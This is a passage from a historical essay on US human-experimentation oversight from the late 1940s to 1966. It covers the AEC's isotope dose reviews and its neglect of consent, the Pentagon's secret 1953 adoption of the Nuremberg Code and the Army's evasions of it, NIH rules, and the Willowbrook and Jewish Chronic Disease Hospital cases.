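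A project at the Walter E. Fernald School in Massachusetts, a state institution for children whom officials classed as "mentally retarded", involved both principles. ACHRE points out that many residents had arrived without that diagnosis because the state also admitted people for other reasons. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fed some of the students breakfasts containing tiny amounts of radioactive iron or calcium to learn how the body absorbs those minerals. According to ACHRE, the National Institutes of Health, the AEC and the Quaker Oats Company funded the research.

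The doses were small. In one of the studies, 19 boys drank radioactive calcium in their milk at a single breakfast. Deseret News' *Radioactive meals fed to disabled teens* (1993) cites a Harvard radiation-safety director's estimate that this exposed them to about a third of the radiation most Americans would receive over a lifetime from nuclear weapons test fallout. The researchers published the work in scholarly journals.

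They were less open with the families. In May 1953 Clemens Benda, the school's clinical director, wrote to parents about a calcium study. He described the students as "voluntarily participating" and asked whether the parents objected, but did not mention radioactive tracers. The researchers treated a parent's failure to reply as approval.

Benda was much more careful with the AEC, which allowed the researchers to give each ordinary subject one microcurie of calcium-45. That September he asked the subcommittee for permission to give fifty microcuries to a ten-year-old who had a degenerative disease and only a few months to live. He noted that it had allowed higher doses for other investigators' dying patients, and the AEC agreed. The 1948 conditions required the patient's consent, but ACHRE mentions only the general letter to parents. The child died before the researchers could finish the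 study.

Benda had asked a federal committee to approve the size of one dose, but his letter to parents did not tell them that the study involved radiation. Four decades later, MIT's president, Charles Vest, responded to the university's internal review by saying he was sorry that at least some of the young people and their parents apparently had not known about the radioactive tracers, according to MIT News' *MIT reviews Fernald nutrition studies; Vest expresses concern*.

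### What the AEC achieved

The table compares how the isotope programme treated the two principles from 1947 until 1956, when the AEC began to require consent from healthy volunteers.

| | Radiation dose | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| What the AEC told applicants | Detailed conditions for each type of isotope and subject | Required only for larger doses to very sick patients |
| What an applicant needed before shipment | Approval from a local committee and usually from the AEC's subcommittee | Nothing, in most cases |
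| Who could check | Both committees | Usually only the researcher and the subject |
| What a violator could lose | The supply of every isotope | Nothing that ACHRE recorded |
| What ACHRE found | Risk kept low "with substantial success" | Little evidence of rules or practices, except with healthy subjects |

The Commission's dose checks limited risk, but not completely. ACHRE examined 21 projects in which researchers had given isotopes to children who could not benefit medically. In some experiments of this kind, the children received iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer. ACHRE estimated that about 500 people had faced a risk above its threshold of one extra cancer per 1,000 subjects. It expected 1.3 additional cases of thyroid cancer in the whole group, a cancer doctors can cure more than 90 percent of the time. In a different kind of study, seriously ill patients received experimental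 treatment with radioactive gallium, developed radiation sickness and died soon afterwards. ACHRE could not determine whether the treatment had hastened their deaths.

Tracer doses are small, so most tracer studies would probably have been harmless even without committees. Reviewers' changes to particular plans, such as the phosphorus study, are better evidence that the system worked.

### Was it the enforcement?

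The AEC surely checked doses rather than consent partly because a dose is easier to check than a conversation. But that doesn't explain why it didn't ask about consent. Wilson had designed his first rule to leave proof, with two doctors' signatures in an official record. In 1948 Aebersold likewise suggested that a group of doctors sign a statement before the AEC classed a patient as dying. The commission could have added a similar line about consent to its application form. Some doctors would have signed it without explaining anything to the patient, but they would at least have learned that the rule existed.

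X-rays and other external radiation also count against this explanation. Doctors can measure those doses too, yet ACHRE found no evidence of a parallel system for reviewing their risks, and a hospital with its own X-ray machine did not need a shipment from the AEC.

Another possibility is that doctors supported the dose rules because they were at risk too. Doctors, nurses and technicians handled the isotopes, and protecting them was one of the main purposes of the reviews. That may be why institutions set up local committees with so little apparent resistance. But it can't explain a limit of half a microcurie per kilogram in a child, which mainly protects the child.

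A much stronger argument is that doctors already cared about not injuring patients and cared much less about asking for their consent. If so, doses might have stayed fairly low without any review. Good intentions were not always enough, since the phosphorus investigator had proposed up to twice the dose that the subcommittee finally accepted. But they must have made the reviewers' work easier, because the subcommittee was correcting people who shared its aim. A committee that demanded consent would have met resistance from doctors like Shields Warren, who saw no need for it.

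So the dose rule had two advantages over the consent rule: the AEC enforced it, and doctors believed in it. The comparison is good evidence that a principle achieves little when the agency that declares it neither tells people about it nor checks that they follow it. It is weaker evidence of how much checking for consent would have achieved in 1950.

The AEC also had its own reasons for enforcing its rules on radiation doses while neglecting its rule on consent. Aebersold told Wilson that the public and scientists judged much of the commission's success by how liberally it distributed materials and information. A radiation accident would have damaged that reputation, and a form asking patients to accept radiation in writing might have damaged it too. An agency with the power to stop research may still not use it to enforce a rule it finds inconvenient.

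### The committees take on consent

The AEC's first isotope regulations, issued in 1951, covered facilities and personnel but not consent. In a February 1956 guide for applicants, the AEC allowed researchers to give isotopes to healthy people for experimental purposes only if they were volunteers who had been told the intent of the study and the effects of radiation. The same guide dropped the AEC's explicit requirement for consent from dying patients, and ACHRE could not establish whether the AEC had intended this.

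In 1965 the commission asked applicants for experimental and other non-routine uses to confirm that they would obtain consent from their subjects, including patients. It allowed exceptions where consent was not feasible or where, in the investigator's professional judgment, asking was against the subject's best interests, so a doctor could still decide not to ask a patient.

Some local committees moved faster. In 1955 the University of Michigan's committee considered an application to give healthy volunteers radioactive sodium and potassium, at doses that could exceed the permissible maximum. The members could not decide whether this was justifiable, and suggested more sensitive counters so that the researcher could use smaller doses. In December 1956 they set dose limits for volunteers given these isotopes and required each one to sign a release, as ACHRE describes. In it, the volunteer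 declared that he was taking the injection voluntarily and understood the dose to be within the committee's limits. The recommended wording did not cover the purpose of the experiment or the effects of radiation, although the AEC had told researchers ten months earlier to explain both.

By 1967 the Michigan committee required subjects to explain the experiment and its risks back to the researcher, who had to write down what they had discussed. This gave the committee much better evidence of what was said, although it still depended on the researcher to record the conversation honestly.

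The AEC had not created the local committees to check consent. ACHRE thought the AEC had, probably unwittingly, given institutions a structure they could use when concern about consent grew in the 1960s. In 1966 the Public Health Service had also begun to require consent in the research it funded, so the Michigan committee was not acting in isolation. But Michigan's researchers already needed the committee's permission, and it could add a question about consent to a form they already had to fill in.

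## 1953 to 1975: the Pentagon adopts the Nuremberg Code in secret

On 26 February 1953 the new Secretary of Defense, Charles E. Wilson, ordered the Army, Navy and Air Force to follow the Nuremberg Code in their research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. His order copied most of the Code word for word. It also required written consent and a senior official's approval before each experiment, neither of which was in the Code. The AEC had already called for written consent in November 1947, but had done little to tell researchers. Wilson's order was Top Secret, so officials could not simply hand it to the researchers who were supposed to follow it.

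### From a nuclear aircraft to the Nuremberg Code

The policy grew out of the Air Force's research in the late 1940s into a nuclear-powered plane, for which it needed to know how much radiation the crew could stand. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997), the project's medical advisers argued for experiments on volunteers in April 1949. Animals of different species, and even different strains of one species, reacted differently to the same dose. Doctors had irradiated cancer patients, but often could not tell the effects of the radiation from those of the disease. Nobody had accurate figures for the doses people received at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The advisers wanted the experiments to follow the AMA's three rules of 1946. Robert Stone, who had received the AEC's letter on informed consent in November 1947, was one of the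 doctors who argued that there was no other way to get the information.

Shields Warren of the AEC opposed the proposed radiation experiments. Moreno reports that when a joint panel discussed using "prisoner volunteers", Warren answered that the country had only recently finished "trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". The Navy supported the experiments. The Army was more cautious, and its Assistant Secretary suggested starting with one or two cancer patients who needed intense radiation anyway. A Pentagon medical committee endorsed the plan in November 1949, withdrew its support in February 1950 and gave a qualified endorsement in May. That November, Brigadier General James Cooney proposed irradiating 200 volunteers from the services, but the AEC's advisers decided that such experiments were not justified. By the end of the year the two agencies had dropped the idea.

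The Air Force still wanted the data. In October 1950 it wrote in a contract document that "top military authority" had forbidden direct experiments, and that it therefore had to use patients who were already receiving radiation as treatment. From 1951 it paid the MD Anderson Hospital in Houston to record patients' radiation sickness and test their coordination, but it did not pay for the radiation itself.

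In 1952 the Pentagon returned to the question of human experiments because it suspected that the Soviet Union was making progress in chemical and biological warfare. That October, Stephen Jackson, a Defense Department lawyer, advised the department to adopt the Nuremberg principles in full because they "already had international juridical sanction". He added a ban on using prisoners of war. Moreno finds Jackson's advice remarkable because no American court cited the Code until 1973. Anna Rosenberg, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Manpower, recommended that subjects give their consent in writing before a witness.

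Other officials did not want a written policy at all. In November 1952 the secretary of the Committee on Medical Sciences warned that one "would focus unnecessary attention on the legal aspects of the subject", according to Lederer. Shields Warren had made a similar objection to release slips in veterans' hospitals. The presidential election then delayed the decision, because the outgoing administration preferred to leave it to the Secretary who would have to carry it out. The new Secretary, Wilson, who had until recently been the head of General Motors, signed the policy within weeks of taking office. Moreno doubts that Wilson had much time to study the matter, and suggests that his experience of labour relations may have taught him the value of a written contract.

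Wilson's order authorises the three services to experiment on people, within limits. It opens by calling human subjects "the only feasible means" of realistically testing defences against these weapons. *The Only Feasible Means* (1996), a history of the policy in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that officials concentrated on whether to allow human experiments at all, ignoring the research already under way and leaving open the ethical questions about how to conduct it. That may be why the order gives so few practical details.

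### What Wilson added to the Code

The Department of Defense's order, *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), required each subject to sign a document that explained the experiment and its dangers. At least one witness had to confirm the signature in writing. Researchers had to use as few volunteers as possible. Wilson also banned all experiments likely to kill or disable someone, dropping the exception that the judges had tentatively allowed when the doctors also served as subjects.

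The largest addition was prior approval. The Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to receive a description of each experiment's nature and purpose and the name of the person in charge. The experiment could not begin until the Secretary had approved it and that person in writing and told the Secretary of Defense.

A service Secretary's approval under Wilson's order was still a weaker check than the AEC's control of isotopes. The AEC's reviewers saw the proposed dose, but a Secretary could approve an experiment without seeing the dose or the consent form, and he ran the department that wanted the results.

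The order covered only atomic, biological and chemical warfare research, so it did not apply to a trial of a malaria drug on soldiers. The subjects it mentions are members of the armed services and civilians on duty at the installations doing the research. On a plain reading, it did not cover patients in a civilian hospital, even if the Pentagon paid for the study.

### Who received the order

Wilson addressed the order to the three service Secretaries, with copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Research and Development Board, which coordinated military science. The next day Astrid Kraus, the board's director of administration, asked for permission to copy it for five committees that dealt directly with human experiments. The Secretary's office refused. The Department of Defense later said that the classification was consistent with that of other papers about weapons of mass destruction.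 But the order contains no technical information about weapons, and Lederer finds the reasons for classifying it "less than clear".

The Army moved quickly anyway. By the end of March it had sent the policy to seven senior offices, including those of the Surgeon General and the Chief Chemical Officer. A biochemist's memorandum shows that the policy had reached researchers in the Chemical Corps, the branch responsible for chemical weapons, by 12 May. On 20 May Robert Stevens, the Secretary of the Army, approved a draft directive implementing the policy and asked whether the Army could lower the classification so that more people could see it. The Chief of Staff issued the directive on 30 June. The stamp on Wilson's memorandum shows that it remained classified until 22 August 1975. Lederer gives the declassification date as 1954, which may refer to the Army's version.

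Universities and private laboratories did much of the Army's medical research under contract. The Chief of Staff's directive raised the question of whether the policy covered this work but left the answer unclear. In March 1954 the Army's Surgeon General wrote that his staff should use the policy "as far as applicable as a non-mandatory guide" for contract research. Because the Army was paying these researchers, it could have made written consent a condition of funding, much as the AEC could set conditions for isotope users, but the Army chose not to.

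Air Force headquarters forwarded the policy to six senior officers by 10 March 1953, and the department's search in the 1990s found no sign that it went any further. The Air Force's 1952 regulation on research had required an officer to justify his study and describe its design, but did not mention consent. Its regulations first required informed consent in October 1965, more than twelve years after Wilson's order.

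The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which handled nuclear weapons matters for all three services, reported directly to the Joint Chiefs, who had their own copy of the policy. The project's staff knew by November 1953 that a policy existed, but there is no record that anyone formally sent it to them.

### The Navy's older rule

The searchers also found no evidence that the order was passed down below the Secretary of the Navy. But the Navy needed it least, because it already had rules of its own. In 1932 its Secretary had approved a study using divers on condition that they were informed volunteers, and by 1943 all research on service personnel required the Secretary's approval. In 1951 the Navy added to its medical department's manual a ban on any medical experiment on its personnel without the Secretary's prior approval, and allowed only voluntary participation. The Bureau of Medicine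 and Surgery had to review each study first.

The Navy already required much of what Wilson ordered, and it kept the rule in a manual where its doctors could find it. The rule covered all medical experiments on naval personnel, not only those connected with three kinds of weapon. The Navy did not require written consent until 1967.

The Navy's conduct was not always as good as its rules. During the Second World War the Naval Research Laboratory exposed sailors to mustard gas in sealed chambers. It had recruited many of them with offers of extra leave and told them little about the danger. The Navy already required the Secretary's approval by then, but this did not guarantee that subjects knew what they were volunteering for.

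### What the Army Inspector General found

In 1975, amid questions from Congress and the press about drug experiments on soldiers, the Secretary of the Army asked the Inspector General's office to investigate. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) summarises the resulting report by James Taylor and William Johnson, which mainly covers the years from about 1950 to 1975.

The best evidence that the policy had an effect comes from August 1953, when the Army sent seven projects for approval. Five involved nerve agents, one involved the choking gas phosgene, and one involved blister agents and other substances. Some Army researchers evidently knew the rule and used the approval procedure within two months of the directive. There is much less evidence that the AEC's 1947 letters on consent had an effect.

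But officials had been discussing how to narrow the rule since before the directive came out. At a meeting in March 1953 at Edgewood Arsenal, the Army's chemical weapons centre in Maryland, some recommended that "nonhazardous" tests should not need approval. Their example was training exercises in which men in gas masks went through chambers filled with concentrated mustard gas. Another proposal would have limited the Code to biological warfare tests, leaving out chemical and radiation research, but this one failed.

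The Army's June directive required the Secretary's approval for all projects but did not describe in detail which kinds of experiment needed it. Taylor and Johnson called the omission a "loophole" that permitted "selective compliance". In Operation Top Hat, for example, at Fort McClellan in Alabama, the Army used Chemical Corps personnel to test ways of decontaminating people and equipment after exposure to biological agents, mustard gas and nerve gas. The men had not volunteered, and nobody had informed them. The Army did not submit the operation for approval because it classed it as a "local field exercise", which made participation an ordinary duty.

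A soldier can't usually refuse a duty, so the label removed the need for consent as well as approval. Armies do have to train people to survive gas attacks, and they can't ask for a signed form before every drill. But Top Hat was meant to test whether the decontamination methods worked, so it is hard to see it as just a drill.

Researchers who did ask for approval often submitted a plan for a whole class of drugs instead of one drug at stated doses. Officials approved a project called "Retention of Nerve Gas in the Human Respiratory Tract" after only a cursory look, although the proposal did not list the nerve agents the researchers would use. When the Army began studying psychochemicals, drugs that disturb the mind, in 1955, it was still approving general types of research. A Secretary who does not know the drug or the dose cannot judge whether the risk is acceptable or whether a consent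 form describes it properly.

By 1957 researchers were testing more potent nerve agents without sending the plans for approval. They justified this by treating the tests as extensions of projects that the Army had approved years earlier. A reviewer would have needed to know about the greater potency, because it meant that a smaller amount could cause the same harm. This was true even if each new compound may have looked like a small step from the last.

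In 1959 the Secretary of the Army, Wilber Brucker, gave blanket approval to all projects using "non-lethal incapacitating agents", chemicals meant to put soldiers out of action without killing them. Brucker had the authority to reject any experiment on Army volunteers, but his approval covered even experiments that nobody had designed yet.

In 1962 the Army put Wilson's policy into a formal regulation and extended it from unconventional weapons to every field of research, though it excluded clinical research until 1973. Taylor and Johnson found that policy and practice were very inconsistent from 1959 until 1975, when Acting Secretary Norman Augustine suspended all Army research with human volunteers.

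At about the same time, a general testified that Defense Department policy prohibited research on anyone who had not given "free and informed consent". According to the text published by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, he added that the department's standards equalled or exceeded those of other federal agencies. He cited Wilson's 1953 order as the basic policy, and the order did require such consent.

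### Sergeant Stanley

James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 to test protective clothing and equipment against chemical weapons. During the tests, researchers secretly gave him LSD. He found out in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study of the volunteers who had received the drug.

Stanley had agreed to a different experiment from the one the researchers carried out. His case shows that a file can call someone a "volunteer" even if he didn't consent to what was done to him. Wilson's order required the researchers to tell him the experiment's purpose and its possible effects on his health. He had the strongest reason of anyone outside the programme to complain, but for seventeen years he didn't know there was anything to complain about.

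He then sued. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled against him under the Feres doctrine, which bars members of the armed forces from suing the government over injuries "incident to service". Four of the nine justices would have let him sue the officials responsible, and according to ACHRE, the dissenting opinions invoked the Nuremberg Code. Moreno writes that it was the only Supreme Court case in which any justice had commented on the Code. Under the Code, each experimenter had a personal duty that he could not delegate "with impunity", but the ruling meant that Stanley could not sue the people who had experimented on him, because he had been a soldier at the time.

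### The Cincinnati patients

The Pentagon also continued to gather radiation data from sick people. From 1960 to 1971 it funded a study at the University of Cincinnati in which doctors gave about 90 cancer patients whole-body or partial-body radiation. Most of the patients were poor, and most were Black. The military wanted to know how radiation would affect soldiers' ability to fight, and whether a laboratory test could show how large a dose a soldier had received. The money came from the successor to the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which had apparently never received a formal copy of Wilson's order.

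Eugene Saenger, the radiologist in charge, maintained that the radiation was a treatment for the patients' cancer and that the Pentagon was paying only for the measurements. The Air Force had made the same arrangement in Houston a decade earlier. In its chapter on total-body irradiation, ACHRE describes the post-war studies as relying on sick patients "in place of healthy 'normals'".

The doctors did not use written consent forms until 1965. If the subjects had been soldiers at an Army laboratory, Wilson's order would have required a signed and witnessed form from the beginning, as well as a service Secretary's approval. For patients at a university hospital, the Army had offered only its non-mandatory guide, so the study could go on for years without clearly breaking the Pentagon's policy.

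Martha Stephens, who taught English, and other junior faculty members obtained the researchers' reports to the Pentagon and published a critical account of the study in early 1972. They helped to stop the study, and the university gave up the military funding that year.

### Secrecy, loose definitions and the lack of inspection

Taylor and Johnson mainly blamed secrecy. They concluded that keeping the projects, the programme and even the guidelines secret had left ample room for misunderstanding, ignorance and outright disregard of the rules. Their explanation is convincing for the Air Force and the Special Weapons Project, at least regarding the secrecy of the guidelines, because there is little sign that researchers in either ever saw Wilson's order.

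The secrecy does not explain what happened in the Army's chemical programme. Officials at Edgewood were discussing the guidelines within weeks, and the Army submitted seven projects that summer. The people who later stopped submitting plans for new nerve agents could cite an earlier approval, so they must have known that approval was necessary. Publishing the rule in 1953 would probably have helped the soldiers more than the researchers, because a soldier who knew he was entitled to a written explanation could have asked for one.

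Keeping the experiments secret probably did more damage than keeping the rule secret. It prevented journalists, members of Congress and outside doctors from examining the experiments, and Stanley from learning what had happened to him. Some secrecy about weapons research was unavoidable during the Cold War, but the Army could have kept a nerve agent's formula secret while letting someone outside the programme check whether a volunteer had signed a form.

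Loose definitions better explain Top Hat and the approval of whole classes of drugs. The Army could have defined any deliberate exposure to a chemical agent as an experiment and required a new approval for a new compound or a higher dose. This would have made the evasions harder to defend, but it would not have stopped Brucker, who had the power to give approval and gave it in bulk. Someone also has to apply any definition, and in 1953 the people who decided that Top Hat was a field exercise belonged to the organisation that wanted to run it.

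Wilson made the three Secretaries responsible for compliance, but his order did not provide for inspectors to visit laboratories, read the signed forms or talk to the volunteers. The Army had an Inspector General throughout the period, but his office produced its report on the volunteer programme 22 years after the order, when Congress and the press were already asking questions. Taylor and Johnson were able to work out long afterwards which approvals were missing, so an inspector in 1957 could probably have noticed that nobody had submitted the new nerve agents for approval.

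It is less certain whether he could have done anything about it, because he would have reported to the same Army leadership that approved whole classes of drugs and, two years later, gave blanket approval for incapacitating agents. The record contains no period when the Army tried regular inspection, so the case for it rests on what an inspector could have seen. An inspector would have needed the power to stop an experiment, or at least to report it to someone outside the Army.

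## 1953 to 1966: hospitals rely on the investigator's judgment

Nine months after the Pentagon's secret order, the NIH wrote rules for the Clinical Center, the research hospital it had just opened in Bethesda, Maryland. The NIH asked other doctors to review dangerous experiments before they began, which was more than most American hospitals did. But the investigator usually decided whether his own experiment was dangerous enough to need review, and the rules applied only at that hospital.

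### The Clinical Center's rules

NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953) contains the policy of 17 November 1953, which gave "primary responsibility" to the principal investigator, the doctor in charge of a study. He had to submit any unestablished, nonstandard or unusually hazardous procedure to a committee in his own NIH institute, but he did not have to send every project to a central committee. The institute's committee considered whether the procedure was necessary and ethical, and whether the hospital had the staff and equipment to reduce the danger. It could approve the plan, ask for changes, reject it or refer it to the hospital's Medical Board.

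Under the NIH's policy, a doctor could not skip the review just because other researchers had published the same technique and reported no harm. The definition of a hazard also included withholding or delaying a treatment that was known to work.

The NIH's rules on consent had three levels. Every patient was to hear an explanation of the study and its dangers. If a procedure departed from accepted practice, the doctor also had to obtain the patient's voluntary agreement and write the main points of the explanation on the chart, with any problems the patient raised. The patient had to sign a statement only if the doctor or a reviewing committee thought the hazard unusual. A note of what the doctor said and how the patient answered may be better evidence of consent than a signature, even though the NIH's rule looks weaker than the Pentagon's, which had required every subject to sign.

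Healthy volunteers had more protection than patients. Frankel (1972), in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, reports that every project using healthy volunteers went to a committee of the Medical Board, but a project on patients went there only if someone referred it. James Shannon, who directed the NIH from 1955 to 1968, told Frankel that officials had thought it would be "intrusive" for administrators to come between a doctor and his patient.

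When Shannon later read the institutes' research plans, he found that doctors too often called a procedure safe because someone had already used it on patients with a particular disease. They were performing nonstandard procedures on sick people to gather information, without the careful review that the same procedures would have received if done on healthy people. The Army's researchers had similarly used old approvals to cover new nerve agents. Frankel does not suggest that the NIH's doctors were trying to evade the rule, and they may have thought of these procedures as part of caring for a patient.

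### Grants without conditions

Most of the research that the NIH funded took place outside the NIH, and the Clinical Center's rules did not cover the researchers who did it. Fletcher's *Human Experimentation* (1967) gives the NIH's 1965 appropriations as $545 million for outside research, about seven times the $77 million for its own.

These researchers had to pass two reviews. A panel of scientists judged the merit of each proposal, and an advisory council then judged whether it suited the institute's mission. Neither group had to apply a particular ethical rule. Once the NIH approved a grant, the investigator and his university were responsible for the work for up to seven years. The NIH could have withheld money as the AEC withheld isotopes, but it used this power to choose good science.

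In the late 1950s officials considered adopting the Nuremberg Code, or something like it, for the whole grant programme. According to Donald Chalkley, an NIH official whom Frankel interviewed, they dropped the idea largely because they could not write one code to fit every kind of biomedical research. This is a weak reason for having no review, since the AEC's subcommittee had managed by considering applications one at a time. The number of grants was a more serious obstacle. By 1970 the NIH was awarding more than 11,000 a year, about 30 percent of them for research on people, far too many for a committee as small as the AEC's.

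### What the departments had written down

In January 1960 the NIH paid the Boston University Law-Medicine Research Institute to find out how clinical researchers were dealing with these questions. Two years later the institute wrote to 86 departments of medicine, and 52 replied.

Nine of the departments said they had a document setting out their procedures. Another five were writing one or favoured having one. The institute found that only two of the nine documents were general guidelines for all clinical research. Sixteen departments used special consent forms for research.

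Fifteen years after the Nuremberg judgment, only two of the 52 departments that answered had general written guidelines. The true proportion among all 86 was probably lower, because departments without guidelines had less reason to answer. These figures cover the departments' procedures and don't measure what doctors told their patients.

American doctors had long left the matter to the individual investigator. In 1916 the AMA considered requiring informed consent in clinical research and dismissed the idea (American College of Surgeons, 2022).

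### The 1962 drug law

Congress first required consent from research subjects in the Drug Amendments of 1962. The law resulted from long Senate hearings on the drug industry and the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide was sold in other countries, but ACHRE notes that patients in the United States could get it only through clinical trials.

Under the new law, doctors testing an experimental drug had to tell people that it was experimental and get consent from them or their representatives. They could leave this out if they considered it "not feasible" or, "in their professional judgment", against the subject's best interests. The AEC copied this exception into its own rules three years later.

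The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could keep a new drug off the market, which gave it the power to enforce the consent clause. The exception took away much of that power, because a doctor who had not asked a patient for consent could say he had judged it unwise, and he didn't need anyone to agree. The exception made sense for some patients, such as those who arrived unconscious. But the doctors most likely to use it widely were those who already thought that talking about experiments upset sick people.

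The law also covered only drugs. Senator Jacob Javits complained to the Surgeon General in 1965 that patients in other kinds of experiments had no such protection. By 1967, according to Fletcher, the FDA required written consent and gave examples of when a doctor could do without it. The agency had thus begun to define an exception that Congress had left to the doctor.

### The Declaration of Helsinki

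The World Medical Association adopted its own rules, the Declaration of Helsinki, in June 1964. The original text, which Williams (2008) reprints in *The Declaration of Helsinki and public health*, divides research by its purpose.

If the research was part of a patient's treatment, the doctor "must be free" to try a new measure that he thought might save life, restore health or relieve suffering. He should obtain consent after a full explanation "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". This allowed him to withhold the explanation if he thought it would harm the patient.

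Before starting research with no therapeutic value to the subject, the doctor had to explain its nature, purpose and risks and obtain free consent, normally in writing. The subject could withdraw at any time, a broader right than the Nuremberg judges had given. A guardian could consent for someone who was legally incompetent, which allowed research on children. But the next clause called for subjects who were able "to exercise fully" their power of choice, which a small child cannot do.

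These stricter rules covered both healthy volunteers and patients in experiments that were not meant to treat them. But the doctor decided whether an experiment was meant as treatment, as Eugene Saenger did in Cincinnati.

The association described its standards as "only a guide" and could not check whether anyone followed them. Williams explains that the association left the protection of subjects to the researchers because it had no laws or ethics committees to rely on. In 1975, after a series of scandals, it called for an independent committee to review each project in advance and made compliance a condition of publishing the results.

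### The Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital

In July 1963 doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected cancer cells into 22 seriously ill patients. Chester Southam, a researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, wanted to see how the immune systems of very sick people would respond. He and Emanuel Mandel, the hospital's director of medicine, worked together and believed the cells were harmless. They told the patients that they were going to do something experimental, but not that it involved cancer cells, and they did not ask for written consent.

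The hospital's grievance committee reviewed the experiment that September and approved it, and the board of directors accepted the committee's report. One director, William Hyman, was not satisfied and asked to see the patients' records. The hospital refused. Hyman sued, won, lost on appeal and won again in New York's highest court in 1965. By then the hospital had decided that the research could continue only with patients' written, informed consent.

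His lawsuit also led the state to investigate. The Regents of the University of the State of New York, who control licences for every profession in the state except law, found both doctors guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct. Fletcher explains that the Regents objected to the doctors withholding a fact that the patients needed in order to decide, not to the purpose of the experiment. The Regents suspended both licences for a year, then stayed the suspension on condition of good behaviour, so neither man had to stop practising.

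The American Association for Cancer Research elected Southam vice president in 1967, and he became president the following year. Its members may have been honouring his science without approving of what he told the patients, or they may have thought that harmless injections did not call for a full explanation. Either way, he kept his standing among the colleagues whose opinion mattered most to his career, despite a state finding of fraud.

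The Regents were an enforcement body that could impose a severe penalty, but they did not routinely see what happened on hospital wards. They learned of this experiment because a director was willing to sue his own hospital. The patients could hardly have complained, since nobody had told them about the cancer cells.

### The Livingston report

The Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency, had helped pay for Southam's research. When the hospital was sued over the experiment, it demanded that the service take over its defence. The service refused, and the case was settled, reportedly for a large sum. At a meeting of the service's advisory council in September 1965, one participant said that the service would "look pretty bad" in court, because it had no system for learning whether the research it funded was causing such problems.

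Shannon was already worried about a different case, in which a university surgeon had transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at his institution. Shannon thought the operation, which failed, had no real prospect of helping the patient or teaching doctors anything. He asked Robert Livingston, an NIH official, to study the agency's responsibility.

Livingston reported on 4 November 1964 that institutions differed conspicuously in the conduct they accepted, that the law was unclear, and that there was "no generally accepted professional code" for clinical research. The World Medical Association had adopted the Declaration of Helsinki five months earlier, and the AMA's rules were almost eighteen years old.

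He nevertheless advised the NIH not to write a code, because he thought it would be likely to "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. He thought it would be better for someone outside the government to write one. Friedrich Müller had made a similar argument against a German regulator in 1930. By 1964, however, there was some evidence against this argument, because the AEC had been reviewing human uses of isotopes since the 1940s and doctors had gone on using them.

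Shannon called this part of the report "wholly unsatisfactory". He took Livingston's group to be saying that what a scientist did inside his own institution was no concern of the agency funding it. He agreed that the profession needed a statement of principles, but said that recommending one gave him nothing he could act on.

### Willowbrook

Willowbrook State School on Staten Island, New York, housed more than 5,000 children whom the state classed as mentally retarded. Hepatitis was widespread there. From the mid-1950s, Saul Krugman, Joan Giles and their colleagues deliberately gave the virus to some newly admitted children to learn how the disease spread and how to prevent it. The Armed Forces Epidemiological Board, which advised the Pentagon on infectious disease, sponsored the work.

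Krugman defended the studies for the rest of his career. He wrote that he had gone to Willowbrook because hepatitis and measles were major problems for the children who lived there, not to experiment on retarded children, as critics supposed. He argued that most new arrivals would catch hepatitis anyway and that it was usually mild at that age. His subjects lived in a special unit that protected them from the school's other infections, and he accepted only children whose parents had consented. He could also point to his team's finding in 1960 that a new measles vaccine protected the residents.

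Some of this is persuasive. If nearly every child was going to be infected, the experiment added less risk than it would have in an ordinary school. Krugman also asked parents to decide, whereas the researchers at the Fernald School had treated silence as agreement.

But the children were likely to catch hepatitis because the state kept them in a crowded and dirty institution. The state could have changed those conditions, so the existing risk did not justify the doctors in adding to it. The parents' consent was also doubtful. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes it as probably uninformed, and as suspect because parents feared that the school would not take their children if they refused. Families who could not cope at home had few alternatives.

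Doctors disagreed about Willowbrook. In 1971 Stephen Goldby, a doctor, wrote to the *Lancet* that the work was "unjustifiable", and its editors agreed. According to ACHRE, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) were among those who defended Krugman. A researcher who relied on his profession's judgment could therefore have found prominent support for either view.

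### How Beecher chose his 22 examples

Henry Beecher's "Ethics and Clinical Research", the most famous article of the period, included both Southam's experiment and the Willowbrook studies. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it on 16 June 1966. Beecher was professor of anaesthesia at Harvard and a leading figure in his field.

*Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, by Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, traces the article to a talk Beecher gave to journalists in March 1965 at a conference centre in Michigan. He described 18 experiments he considered unethical and said that such breaches were "almost, one fears, universal". Some colleagues were furious because he had spoken in public and, they thought, presented exceptional cases as common ones. He added 32 examples and sent the paper to *JAMA*, which rejected it. The *New England Journal* accepted it after several rounds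 of revision, by which time he had cut the 50 examples to 22.

In one of Beecher's examples, researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal throat infections, which can lead to rheumatic fever. In another, doctors took a series of experimental X-rays of newborn babies. Beecher left out the investigators' names and the references to their papers, so readers could not look up the papers and judge for themselves. He told Maurice Pappworth, an English doctor who was collecting similar cases, that he wanted to prevent criminal proceedings against the investigators.

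At least one example was open to argument. Defenders of the penicillin study, which ran from 1949 to 1953, replied that when it began nobody knew whether penicillin was the best treatment, and that the study helped settle the question. This is a fair reply to the charge of withholding a proven treatment, at least for the early years, but it doesn't address the charge that the men had not agreed to go without penicillin.

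Beecher wrote that only two of his original 50 examples mentioned consent. He had picked the 50 because he thought they were unethical, so they cannot show how often consent was missing from research in general. Researchers at the time also had little reason to report consent even if they had obtained it. Beecher also warned that a mention of consent meant nothing unless readers knew how fully the patient had been informed.

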